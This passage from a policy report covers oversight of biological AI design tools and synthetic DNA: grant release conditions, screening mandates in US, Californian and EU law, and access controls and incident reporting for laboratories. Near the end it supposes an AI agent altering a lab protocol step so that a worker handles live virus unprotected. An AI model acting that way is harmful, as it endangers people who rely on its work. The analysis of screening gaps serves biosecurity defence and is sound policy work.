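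The cost depends on how many tools need a full evaluation. Suppose the questions cost $1,000 per tool to answer and check, and a full evaluation costs $200,000. Evaluating all 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index would cost about $226 million. Asking the questions about all of them and evaluating only the 57 that the index studied closely would cost about $12.5 million. The government would have to add this money to research budgets.

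A release condition would be easier to enforce than a rule on buying DNA. DNA ordered without screening may sit unnoticed in a laboratory freezer, but a group that publishes a model usually announces it in a paper that lists its funders. An official could compare the paper with the approved release plan. If skipping the assessment saved a group $50,000 in staff time and officials noticed half of all violations, any penalty above $100,000 would be enough to remove the financial incentive. The funder could simply hold back the last part of the grant until it had approved the release.

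Vague funding conditions would be a bigger problem for AI tools than for pathogens. There is no accepted test for whether a model has dangerous abilities, so a university asked to certify that its model has none would be guessing, and its certification would be a poor basis for a fraud case. The conditions should instead cover facts that a developer can check, such as whether it trained the model on a listed set of sensitive viral data. They could require the developer to evaluate the model without requiring it to guarantee that the model is safe.

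Funders could also adapt the rule for DNA suppliers to AI tools, requiring grant recipients to use high-concern tools only through hosts that check their customers. This would be much harder to enforce than the DNA rule, because a university can inspect invoices for DNA but a free download has no invoice. It could also stop careful scientists from using the best tool for harmless work, and it would not affect users without grants. A condition on releasing tools therefore seems a better place to start.

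A condition on public research funding would still miss some important developers. The Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, relies mainly on private donors, and EvolutionaryScale, which made ESM3, is a company. The condition would be better suited to tools such as RoseTTAFold and RFdiffusion, which came from the University of Washington, a major recipient of federal grants. If the condition covered only the funded project, a university group could avoid it by using a donation to pay for a risky model. Covering every biological model the university releases would prevent this, and private foundations could put the same terms in their own grants.

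The government could probably add a release condition without new legislation, since it created both 2026 policies through executive action. But a later president could remove it just as easily. ARI wants Congress to write the DNA screening condition into law because suppliers are less likely to invest in screening if they expect the rule to change. A university group deciding whether to hire someone to assess its models would have the same doubt about a release condition.

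## Screening duties on suppliers of synthetic DNA

A grant condition on buying DNA doesn't affect people without grants. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant. A legal screening duty on suppliers would cover all their customers. California adopted one in September 2026, the European Union is considering one, and a Senate bill would create one nationwide.

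### Why suppliers matter when the design comes from an AI tool

A design from an AI tool can't harm anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and most laboratories order the DNA they need to make it from a supplier. The supplier can check an order without knowing which AI tool the customer used, whether the developer filtered its training data, or whether the weights are public. Screening is therefore one of the few safeguards that can still work after a developer has released a dangerous model.

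Screening DNA orders doesn't stop someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory or makes one of the many chemical poisons that require no DNA. It also doesn't stop an AI tool from advising someone on how to handle a pathogen they already have.

### How voluntary screening grew

In 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from synthetic DNA. A year later the Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that, according to Hopkins, had not vetted the buyer adequately. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. One aim was to stop customers refused by one supplier from going to another with lower standards.

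Under this kind of protocol, software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, notes that the consortium has updated its protocol twice in response to benchtop synthesisers, better screening technology and AI.

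The US government first issued guidance in 2010, also as a voluntary best practice, and did not finalise a revision until 2023, according to Epstein and colleagues. Until the funding rules of 2024, an American supplier that ignored the guidance faced no penalty.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Both figures can be true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA and some suppliers may screen without advertising it.

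The second figure matters more for security. If 70 of 700 suppliers had 80% of the capacity and all 70 screened, most ordinary orders would be checked, but a customer who wanted to avoid screening could still try up to 630 other companies. Zakaria and colleagues add that many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen, often because their governments haven't yet considered the subject rather than because anyone opposes it.

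Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening is expensive to operate, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. The software need not cost much. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, offers a basic tool for checking sequences. ChinaTalk reports that checking customers costs more, though that cost is falling too.

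The Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated that every £1 spent on screening in the UK would avert £3.50 of losses, according to ChinaTalk. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how often screening would prevent a disaster. If screening prevented disasters half as often as assumed, the return would fall to £1.75, which would still justify the cost.

### What happened when researchers placed test orders

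A supplier's statement that it screens doesn't show that its screening works. In an exercise approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 shipped them.

It is hard to accuse any one supplier of wrongdoing, because no single fragment could infect anyone and American law did not forbid shipping it. But the exercise was meant to test whether the system as a whole would catch dangerous orders, and it mostly didn't. The exercise involved only one virus, so it can't give a failure rate for all dangerous orders. Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, which offers free screening software, so he had an interest in showing that existing methods were inadequate.

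Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in similar, realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. This second target is much more demanding than the 80% figure that ChinaTalk reports, because it counts companies instead of capacity.

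### AI-designed proteins and screening software

Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats. AI design tools can propose proteins that might do the same thing as a known toxin but have a different sequence, and the software may miss them.

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested whether several screening programs could detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The programs generally recognised the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones, and some performed much worse than others. After developers updated their software, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions that computer models rated most likely to keep their function.

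The researchers didn't make the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the designs would have worked. The 97% is also an average for one set of designs, and a later design tool might produce designs that evade the same software more often. Still, the result is encouraging because it shows that once somebody finds a gap, suppliers can close much of it without changing how they do business. It also shows why a law shouldn't specify one version of the software.

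Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues). Employees of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, co-wrote the paper. Such cooperation matters because suppliers run the software that researchers need to improve.

One longer-term approach is to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible for proteins because physics and biochemistry greatly limit which sequences work. It recommends starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then moving on to more complex functions of pathogens. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* is less optimistic, predicting that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic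 agents for many years but gradually become less effective as protein design advances.

### Why careful suppliers can lose business

Suppose two suppliers share 100 orders a year. Each earns 10 per order before screening, which costs 2 per order. If both screen or neither does, they get 50 orders each. If only one screens, the other wins 70 orders because it is faster and asks fewer questions. The table shows what a supplier earns in each case.

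| | Rival screens | Rival skips screening |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier screens** | 400 | 240 |
| **Supplier skips screening** | 700 | 500 |

A supplier that skips screening earns 300 more if its rival screens and 260 more if its rival doesn't, so skipping is more profitable either way. The two companies also earn more when neither screens than when both do, so they have no financial reason to agree to screen, and the public bears the risk.

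If the expected penalty is below 260, both suppliers will skip screening. Between 260 and 300, one will skip it and the other will screen, because each does better by doing the opposite of its rival. Above 300, screening is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Making screening free would only partly remove the incentive to skip it. Even if screening cost nothing, the careless supplier would earn another 200 by skipping it if that still won it 70 orders. A government relying on free software would also have to make screening quick enough that customers didn't mind it.

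The example also helps explain why some suppliers ask for regulation. If one supplier screens and its rival doesn't, an enforced mandate would raise the first supplier's profit from 240 to 400 and lower the rival's from 700 to 400. But if neither screens, a mandate would cost each of them 100, so neither has a commercial reason to ask for one.

Real suppliers also worry about their reputation, which the example leaves out. ChinaTalk argues that if screening were a serious competitive burden, the largest companies would avoid it instead of volunteering. The argument is fair for large companies, which would suffer most from a scandal and can spread the cost of screening over many orders. It is weaker for small, little-known suppliers.

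### The June 2026 open letter

On 4 June 2026, AI executives, scientists, security experts and DNA suppliers published an open letter asking legislators to make screening compulsory. The *Monthly Newsletter* (2026) of NSCEB, the national commission on biotechnology, reported 69 signatories that week, and more signed later. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience and Ansa. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published the full text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

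The signatories want suppliers to check sequences, check customers, and keep records of what they make. Records would let investigators trace an order that got through screening, including one that raised no concern by itself, and the signatories expect this to deter misuse. They concede that the evidence on the current threat from AI is "genuinely mixed", but they argue that the case for screening was strong before AI and doesn't depend on any particular view of it.

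Many signatories would gain from a mandate, or at least lose nothing. The suppliers' position matches the 240-to-400 case in the example. Kevin Flyangolts, another signatory, runs Aclid, which sells screening services and would gain customers under a mandate. ChinaTalk points out that the burden would fall mainly on suppliers, not on AI developers. The letter does not commit the AI companies to do anything about their own products. These interests don't make the signatories wrong, and some signatories have no obvious financial interest in the result.

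### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 29 January 2026. The bill would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, wherever the company is based, and anyone who makes, distributes or resells machines for producing them. ARI (2026) presents the bill as a response to President Trump's May 2025 executive order, which asked for legislation on the subject.

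The Commerce Department would have one year to write rules requiring suppliers to check orders against an official list of sequences of concern and to verify customers' identity and legitimacy. It would have to review the rules at least every two years and have a quick way to add new sequences to the list. NIST would also have to research models that predict what a sequence does, which could help screen AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing on the list.

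The bill's best feature is how it would check compliance. Auditors would examine whether suppliers had properly vetted orders and customers, and officials would have procedures for placing test orders at random intervals. A supplier that kept failing could lose its official status as compliant. Recipients of federal funds would then have to stop buying from it, which could cost a large supplier far more than a fine.

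The Attorney General could also sue. A court could order the supplier to stop the violation or to pay up to $500,000 if it is an individual, or $750,000 if it is an organisation. The bill calls these payments "statutory damages", but they work like civil penalties because nobody has to prove that the violation hurt anyone.

The text has some weaknesses. It doesn't explicitly require suppliers to keep records of orders, which the open letter's signatories consider essential. A supplier that fails a test would get a grace period to fix the problem, which is fair if the company made a mistake but also gives careless companies less reason to avoid a first failure. The clause on lawsuits refers to a nonexistent paragraph about the grace period, a drafting error that Congress would need to correct.

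A newer, bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, aims "to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis". Members introduced it on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). It is probably the bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's. Neither bill had become law when the White House issued its own policy for grant recipients in November.

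The House passed a more modest measure, H.R. 3029, in July 2026. The bill would have NIST study how to measure screening and bring companies and officials together to write voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. In the two-supplier example, a voluntary standard alone would change nothing, because skipping screening would still be profitable. But it would make a later mandate more useful, since an auditor needs an agreed way to tell good screening from bad.

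### California's new law

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), which reproduces the final text. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most Californian laws without a special date. Suppliers that make synthetic DNA in the state, or sell it to customers there, must follow the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do. The same applies to makers of benchtop synthesisers.

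The federal framework was written as guidance, so legislators had to turn it into rules. Suppliers in California must now follow the provisions that use the word "should", while those that use "encouraged" are optional. The law imposes no duties on customers unless they are also suppliers or manufacturers.

California's law applies only the September 2024 version of the framework unless the state's legislature adopts later federal changes. This protects the state's rule from a president who wants to weaken the federal one. But a supplier serving both federally funded and private customers in California will have to satisfy both the 2024 version and the new federal policy. The framework's stricter second stage won't apply in the state until 13 October 2027. If the overdue federal guidance on that stage never appears, suppliers will have to work out for themselves what California requires.

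Enforcement is the law's main weakness. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, but the law doesn't provide for audits or test orders. Officials would have to hear about a violation from an employee, a customer or a competitor. Competitors have a reason to report violations, because in the example a supplier that screens loses 160 a year to a rival that doesn't.

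The law could also help victims of an outbreak. Only the Attorney General can collect the penalties, but California courts generally presume that a company was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. In the hypothetical claim, the families of Californian victims could use that presumption against a supplier that sold the technician DNA without screening the order, but they would still have to prove that screening would have stopped him.

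New York could be next. Its Assembly passed a similar bill in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to the health committee, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*. Gammack supports California's decision but warns that a patchwork of state laws would be difficult to administer and easy to get around. The open letter's signatories also want one national standard, and suggest that states base their rules on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicts.

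### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. According to Hopkins, it would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Each member state would audit suppliers, focusing on the riskiest, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it in 2027, so the details may still change. Leaving enforcement to 27 governments creates a risk that a careless supplier will settle in the country that audits least.

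The British government published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. Ignoring it does not put research funding at risk, as it can in the United States. Hopkins observes that Britain has tended to follow the United States on technology policy, so an American mandate might encourage a British one. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory has stalled because of a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

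| | S. 3741 | AB 1864 | EU Biotech Act | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced January 2026, not passed | Signed September 2026 | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 | Published October 2024 |
| How officials check | Audits and random test orders | No routine checks | Audits by member states | No routine checks |
| Maximum penalty for a company | $750,000 | $5,000 a day | 5% of worldwide annual revenue | None |

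### Whether the penalties are large enough

If each unit in the example is worth $1,000, a supplier gains up to $300,000 a year by skipping screening. Under S. 3741, screening becomes the better choice once the supplier faces a 40% yearly chance of paying the full $750,000. California's maximum for a violation that lasts all year is about $1.8 million, so a 16% chance would be enough. A European fine depends on revenue. If the supplier charges $100,000 for each of its 70 orders, a fine of 5% of revenue is $350,000, and the chance would have to be at least 86%.

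For a supplier ten times larger, skipping screening would be worth $3 million, which is more than the maximum fine under either American measure. The fine alone would not deter such a supplier even if it were certain to be caught. The European fine would grow with the company, so the chance of being caught needed to deter it would stay at 86%. These figures depend on invented prices, and a court might fine a company for several violations. But they show that S. 3741 would deter large suppliers mainly through the loss of federally funded customers, and that Congress should consider tying the fine to revenue.

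Random test orders are a relatively cheap way to raise the chance of catching suppliers that don't screen. If a test always exposed such a supplier, and a failure always led to the full fine, officials would need to test two in five suppliers each year to deter the smaller company in the example. The grace period would raise that share, because some failures would lead to a warning instead.

### Orders from abroad

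One objection to screening duties is that a customer refused by an American supplier could order from a foreign one. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and China has no national screening mandate. Two of the largest Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, have joined the industry consortium, but smaller ones may not follow the consortium's protocol.

A rule like S. 3741 would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, who buy around 30% to 40% of the world's total, according to Hopkins. Foreign suppliers that wanted to keep those customers would have to screen their orders. Once suppliers had set up screening, they might use it for all their customers, in which case the rule could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

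That last step is uncertain, because a foreign supplier could save money by screening only its American orders. The rule would then do little to stop someone in a third country who wanted to attack the United States. It would still make ordering from within the United States harder, and customs officers might notice some packages, but only other governments can require suppliers to screen the remaining orders. ChinaTalk recommends putting the subject on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI, because screening would cost both countries little and neither would have to weaken its own AI industry.

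Publicly identifying the suppliers that comply might also help an attacker find those that don't. Sentinel Bio wants it to be hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through. But customers need to know which suppliers comply, so California requires public statements and the federal government will publish a list. The best solution is to make screening so widespread that the suppliers missing from both are few and hard to buy from, which again depends on foreign governments.

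### Split orders and benchtop machines

A supplier sees only the orders placed with it, so it might not recognise a dangerous project whose orders are split among several suppliers. S. 3741 would have suppliers send information about potential sequences of concern to a shared system, which could check for connections between orders. The system would have to protect customers' privacy, because a drug company's orders can reveal what it is working on. It would also miss orders placed with suppliers the law did not cover. The records that the open letter's signatories want could help investigators after an attack, even if no system had detected the connection in time.

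Benchtop synthesisers could let users make DNA without going through a supplier, so both S. 3741 and AB 1864 cover the companies that make these machines. ChinaTalk considers the immediate danger limited because the machines still make shorter DNA, at a higher cost, than commercial suppliers do.

That could change quickly. Monrad and his co-authors at Sentinel Bio report that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways to build genomes from short pieces. They also warn that many current screening protocols may be inadequate against AI agents without further updates. They consider securing benchtop machines essential to their 2030 plan, yet as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full time. Sentinel Bio has promoted screening for years, so its admission that screening may become less robust than it had hoped deserves particular weight.

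### The advantage for large suppliers

A mandate could also protect established companies from competition. Suppose audits, software and a trained reviewer cost any supplier $200,000 a year. A company with 100,000 orders a year would pay $2 per order, while a start-up with 2,000 would pay $100. Hopkins describes this as a risk of regulatory capture, because the companies best able to comply also stand to gain most from the rules and are helping to shape them.

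Smaller suppliers can reduce the cost of screening by using free software or hiring a specialist screening company. Under S. 3741, they could also ask the government for help with ambiguous orders, and the rules would exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks. Hopkins wants NIST to publish clear standards so that new screening companies can enter the market and keep prices down. But nearly all such companies are American, and a Chinese or European supplier may be reluctant to send its customers' orders to one. Free software that suppliers can run on their own computers would avoid that problem.

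## Checks, records and incident reports for users and laboratories

A DNA supplier sees a design only after somebody has finished it. The organisation that hosts a biological AI tool can act earlier, by checking who wants to use the tool and monitoring how they use it. Laboratories can report any accidents that happen later.

Suppose a university vaccine researcher wants to use a tool that predicts how mutations change a virus. The developer trained the tool on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and on new laboratory measurements, and a host runs it on its own servers. The table shows whom the researcher and her university would answer to if everyone involved adopted the main proposals.

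| Step | Who must explain | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for access | Researcher | University, which vouches for her to the host | No access |
| Using the tool | Researcher and university | Host | Loss of access |
| Ordering DNA | Researcher | DNA supplier | Refusal, or a report to the authorities |
| Working in the laboratory | Researcher | University's biosafety officer | A halt to the experiment |
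| Accident with a listed pathogen | University | Government regulator | Loss of registration, a fine or prosecution |

No one listed in the table checks the host. If managed access is voluntary, a host that approves careless applications or ignores its own logs risks only its reputation.

### How a host decides who gets access

NTI's managed access framework, written by Carter and Butchello with advice from more than 30 experts, sorts tools into four risk levels. Users have to meet stricter requirements at each higher level. The requirements are also stricter for downloading a model than for using it on the host's servers.

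| Tool's risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified users who also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users who also have a reason to use it |

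The researcher's tool closely matches the framework's example of level 4. To use it online, she would give an institutional email address, and the host would confirm her identity through a video call or government identification and look for publications or other evidence that she works in science. To download the model, she would also need to document her project, for instance with a grant award, and the host might contact a colleague who knows her plans.

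DNA suppliers often ask for extra verification when an ordered sequence resembles a pathogen's, including a signature from the university's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for AI tools because a tool produces only information. That makes sense for online use, but a level 4 download arguably calls for the stricter check because the host can't take the model back afterwards. A DNA supplier can at least refuse a customer's next order. The framework partly addresses this by suggesting that users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks copying.

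Choosing the level takes judgement. The framework's example of a low-risk tool is a general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory, and it treats laboratory validation as a reason to raise the level. Evo 2 might have fitted the low-risk description until researchers used it to make working bacteriophages.

### Universities that vouch for their researchers

Under the NTI framework, the host can check the researcher directly. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that she apply through her university instead. The university would confirm her identity, role and purpose, and the host would keep a list of universities whose confirmation it accepts. Both would also check government lists of people and organisations under sanctions or export restrictions, and the host would refuse anyone convicted under laws on biological weapons.

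Feldman and colleagues propose three tiers of checks for organisations that host protein design tools. The first is to check users' identities, modelled on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify account holders. The other two are screening the tool's outputs and monitoring each user's behaviour over time. Feldman and colleagues argue that software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so a host should also ask whether it trusts the person designing it.

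A university knows its staff much better than a host does. But it wants them to win grants and publish, so it has a reason to approve them. Feldman and colleagues would counter this by letting a host cut off a whole university that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse tools. If that university had 500 approved researchers, hundreds of innocent people could lose access, so hosts might hesitate to cut it off, just as governments hesitate to withdraw all of a university's grants.

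A small company without a safety committee would need to find an established institution to sponsor it or pay an outside firm to vouch for it. These firms would have the same conflict of interest as auditors, because a firm that rejects too many applicants will lose customers. The host could reduce that risk by no longer accepting referrals from any firm whose clients repeatedly broke the rules.

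Banking is an imperfect model for checking users of biological AI tools. Banks see suspected money laundering constantly, so they can learn which patterns matter. Even so, authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money, according to a 2011 estimate by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Hosts of biological tools have almost no known cases of misuse to learn from. Banking is good evidence that millions of people will tolerate identity checks, but weaker evidence that the checks catch most offenders.

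### What the host monitors

Once the researcher has access, software compares her results with known pathogens and hazardous functions. Her vaccine work will probably trigger alerts. A reviewer then checks whether the results match her stated purpose and lets her continue if they do. Feldman and colleagues contrast this with a user who claims to study mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, but generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. That mismatch would lead to a closer review.

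The host also looks for patterns that no single result would reveal, such as repeated alerts or a sudden change in how someone uses the tool. It may freeze a suspicious result, but a person must review the case before the host suspends anyone. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even counting each user's requests could help, and a few raised the possibility of involving law enforcement.

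Reviewing alerts could be most of the work of monitoring users. Suppose a host has 10,000 users, one of whom intends harm, and that monitoring has a 90% chance of flagging that person but also flags 1% of honest users each year. Reviewers would then question about 100 honest researchers a year. At five hours per review, that would take 500 hours, which a company can manage. If the software flagged 10% of honest users, reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, the work of nearly three full-time staff, and many academic groups have only four people in total.

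A user who loses access to one tool could apply for another, so Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share lists of people and institutions they have excluded. Hosts would report only defined violations, such as confirmed lies in an application, to keep personal suspicions off the list. Sharing lists would make exclusion a much stronger penalty but also make mistakes more harmful, because one wrong entry could shut a researcher out of most major tools. The proposal leaves appeals to each host, but a shared list needs a shared right of appeal, preferably to someone who did not make the original decision.

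### A record that travels with the design

When the researcher orders DNA, the supplier would normally see the sequence and the customer but not how she designed it. Carter and Butchello cite a 2025 NTI white paper by Douglas Densmore and colleagues, *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*. Metadata here means information about a biological design.

Such an exchange could use the signed design record that Carter and Wheeler propose, with the approved project and any completed safety review added. The supplier would then see both the researcher's stated purpose and her design. If the record described a flu vaccine but the sequence came from an unrelated virus, the supplier would ask her to explain.

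The record could also help honest customers. A supplier that receives an alarming sequence currently has to investigate from scratch, and a record showing that the host has already reviewed the project could shorten the delay. Customers would then have a reason to ask for records, which may do more to spread the system than any duty would.

Suppliers shouldn't treat a record as permission, though. Unless the signature covers the exact sequence, a researcher could obtain a record for a harmless design and then order something else. But scientists routinely edit a design before ordering it, so a workable system would need to let a laboratory add its own signed changes. Because the record would also reveal a company's plans to its supplier, it should contain only what the supplier needs.

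Feldman and colleagues suggest adding watermarks, which are hidden signals in a tool's output that identify its source. A watermark might survive when someone discards the record accompanying the output. Users who download the full model can disable both the watermark and the record, so Carter and Butchello suggest that licences require users to keep these features.

### Tools and databases that already check users

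Several hosts of biological data and tools already check who their users are. GISAID, a database of influenza and other viral genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on volunteers, has a committee that decides whether applicants are genuine researchers. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Companies often have commercial as well as safety reasons for such limits.

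Microsoft and IBBIS offer tiered access to the data and software from the Microsoft study of AI-redesigned toxins because some of it could help someone get past DNA screening. This arrangement is the closest match to the NTI framework. An organisation in the same position told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and might need lawyers to write the data agreements.

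Carter and Butchello's six case studies include no figures on approvals, refusals or waiting times, so readers cannot tell whether these checks stop dangerous users, block honest ones or only collect email addresses. One foundation in the study had not needed formal checks because it had dealt mainly with people it already knew. A US national laboratory restricts a detailed model of American epidemics even more tightly. When a federal agency asks a question, the laboratory runs the model itself and briefs the agency on the answer.

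Hosts could publish a few figures on their decisions about applicants with little effort. If a host approved 990 of 1,000 applicants within two days, researchers would have less reason to fear the system. If it refused 300, and most of those refused worked in poorer countries, its funders would know that the criteria needed changing.

### Laboratory certificates and checks by investors

Researchers with good intentions can still have accidents. GovAI argues in its August 2026 agenda that AI policy has focused on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to biosafety, which means preventing accidents and other unintended harm. AI will probably let more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories without safety staff.

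One of GovAI's four priorities is to require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before a host grants access to high-risk AI models. The researcher's laboratory would have to show an assessor that it trains its staff and contains its materials properly. An assessor can check training and containment more easily than a host can check a stranger's intentions.

The certificate would provide little evidence about the risk of misuse, however. The technician in the hypothetical outbreak worked in a university laboratory that might well have passed. A scientist who works only on computers has no laboratory to certify, so she would need an assurance from whoever planned to make her designs. Certificates also need follow-up, because if an assessor visits once and the laboratory loses its safety officer a year later, the host will still see a valid certificate unless someone has to report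 the change.

GovAI also wants insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards before they commit money. Investors can influence start-ups that never apply for a public grant. But an investor, like a judgment-proof developer, can lose only what it has put in, so it has a weak financial reason to pay for a thorough inspection. A standard certificate would make the check cheap, and an insurer facing a large payout would have more reason to insist on it.

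### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. GovAI wants physical containment standards for these laboratories, with stop conditions that halt an experiment until someone reviews it. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes layers of protection against contamination, including air filters, pressure differences that keep air flowing from clean areas to contaminated ones, and decontamination steps that the system enforces between operations.

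*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends separate controls for equipment safety and biosecurity, because good containment doesn't prevent misuse. For example, a device that stops a robot arm can't stop software from releasing a harmful protocol. The paper also recommends that laboratories record which requests they allow, when a person must step in and who holds each responsibility. Safety monitors such as cameras also need testing, because they can miss hazards.

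Software can't pay a fine or lose its job, so the records need to name the person who approved each hazardous step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that an institution should be able to suspend the system immediately, and should give it more independence only after it has proved reliable with less. These are sensible engineering rules, but the institution would still be checking itself. Chan and colleagues describe current controls on laboratories run by AI agents as weak.

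Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, also need to know who those customers are. Someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots perform it in another. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports a proposal for cloud laboratories to screen customers and form a security consortium modelled on the one for DNA suppliers. The consortium would be easier to form now, while there are few such companies. But membership of the DNA consortium is voluntary, so a consortium on the same model would also fail to cover companies that don't join.

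### What happens after a mishap

Suppose an AI agent changes a step in a researcher's protocol, and she notices only after a colleague has handled live virus without the right protection. If the virus is on the US list of especially dangerous pathogens, her university must notify the government immediately, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. If it isn't, the report may go no further than the university's biosafety officer. The organization hosting the agent could warn other users if it learned of the accident, but usually nobody is required to tell it.

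GovAI proposes a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, with a shared set of categories. Without shared categories, one laboratory might blame the agent while another files the same kind of event under human error. A useful report would record what the software recommended, what people did and which safeguard worked or failed. The registry would also need data on how often laboratories use each tool, because ten reports about an agent that has planned 100 experiments are much more worrying than ten about one that has planned 100,000.

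If someone defeated a safeguard, registry staff could send the details to the developer and publish only a general lesson.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

GovAI suggests building the registry on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program. The program regulates American laboratories that hold select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, smallpox and ricin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, no other overarching US law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties.

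*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the select agent rules to a 1996 law on transfers of dangerous agents. Congress tightened them after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. A laboratory must now register, name an official responsible for compliance and get approval before it transfers a listed agent. The FBI checks the records of everyone who wants access to these agents. Researchers are accountable to their institution, which is accountable to federal inspectors.

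| Federal Select Agent Program in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted during the year | 4,210 |
| People refused after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The FBI check turned away about one person for every 234 it approved. The most common reason, in seven of the 18 cases, was unlawful immigration status. These figures don't measure how many dangerous people decided not to apply, and a records check can't detect someone with no record. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had authorised access to anthrax. He died before he could stand trial.

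The Federal Select Agent Program says that eight of the nine reported losses were record-keeping errors and that laboratories recovered the item lost in the other case. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, even inside the building. None of the 273 releases reported in 2024 caused illness, and one of the 215 reported in 2023 involved a worker who fell ill. The 27% rise in reports could mean more accidents or more willingness to report them.

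The programme reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no illness among the public. That is a good record, though nobody knows what would have happened without the rules. IAPS's *Catching bugs* cites as evidence of a positive effect that officials have suspended or revoked at least ten organisations' licences since the early 2000s. Ten in about two decades could also mean that inspectors prefer to help laboratories fix problems. In 2024 one organisation began a voluntary plan to correct its failings, and the programme referred another for investigation and possible fines.

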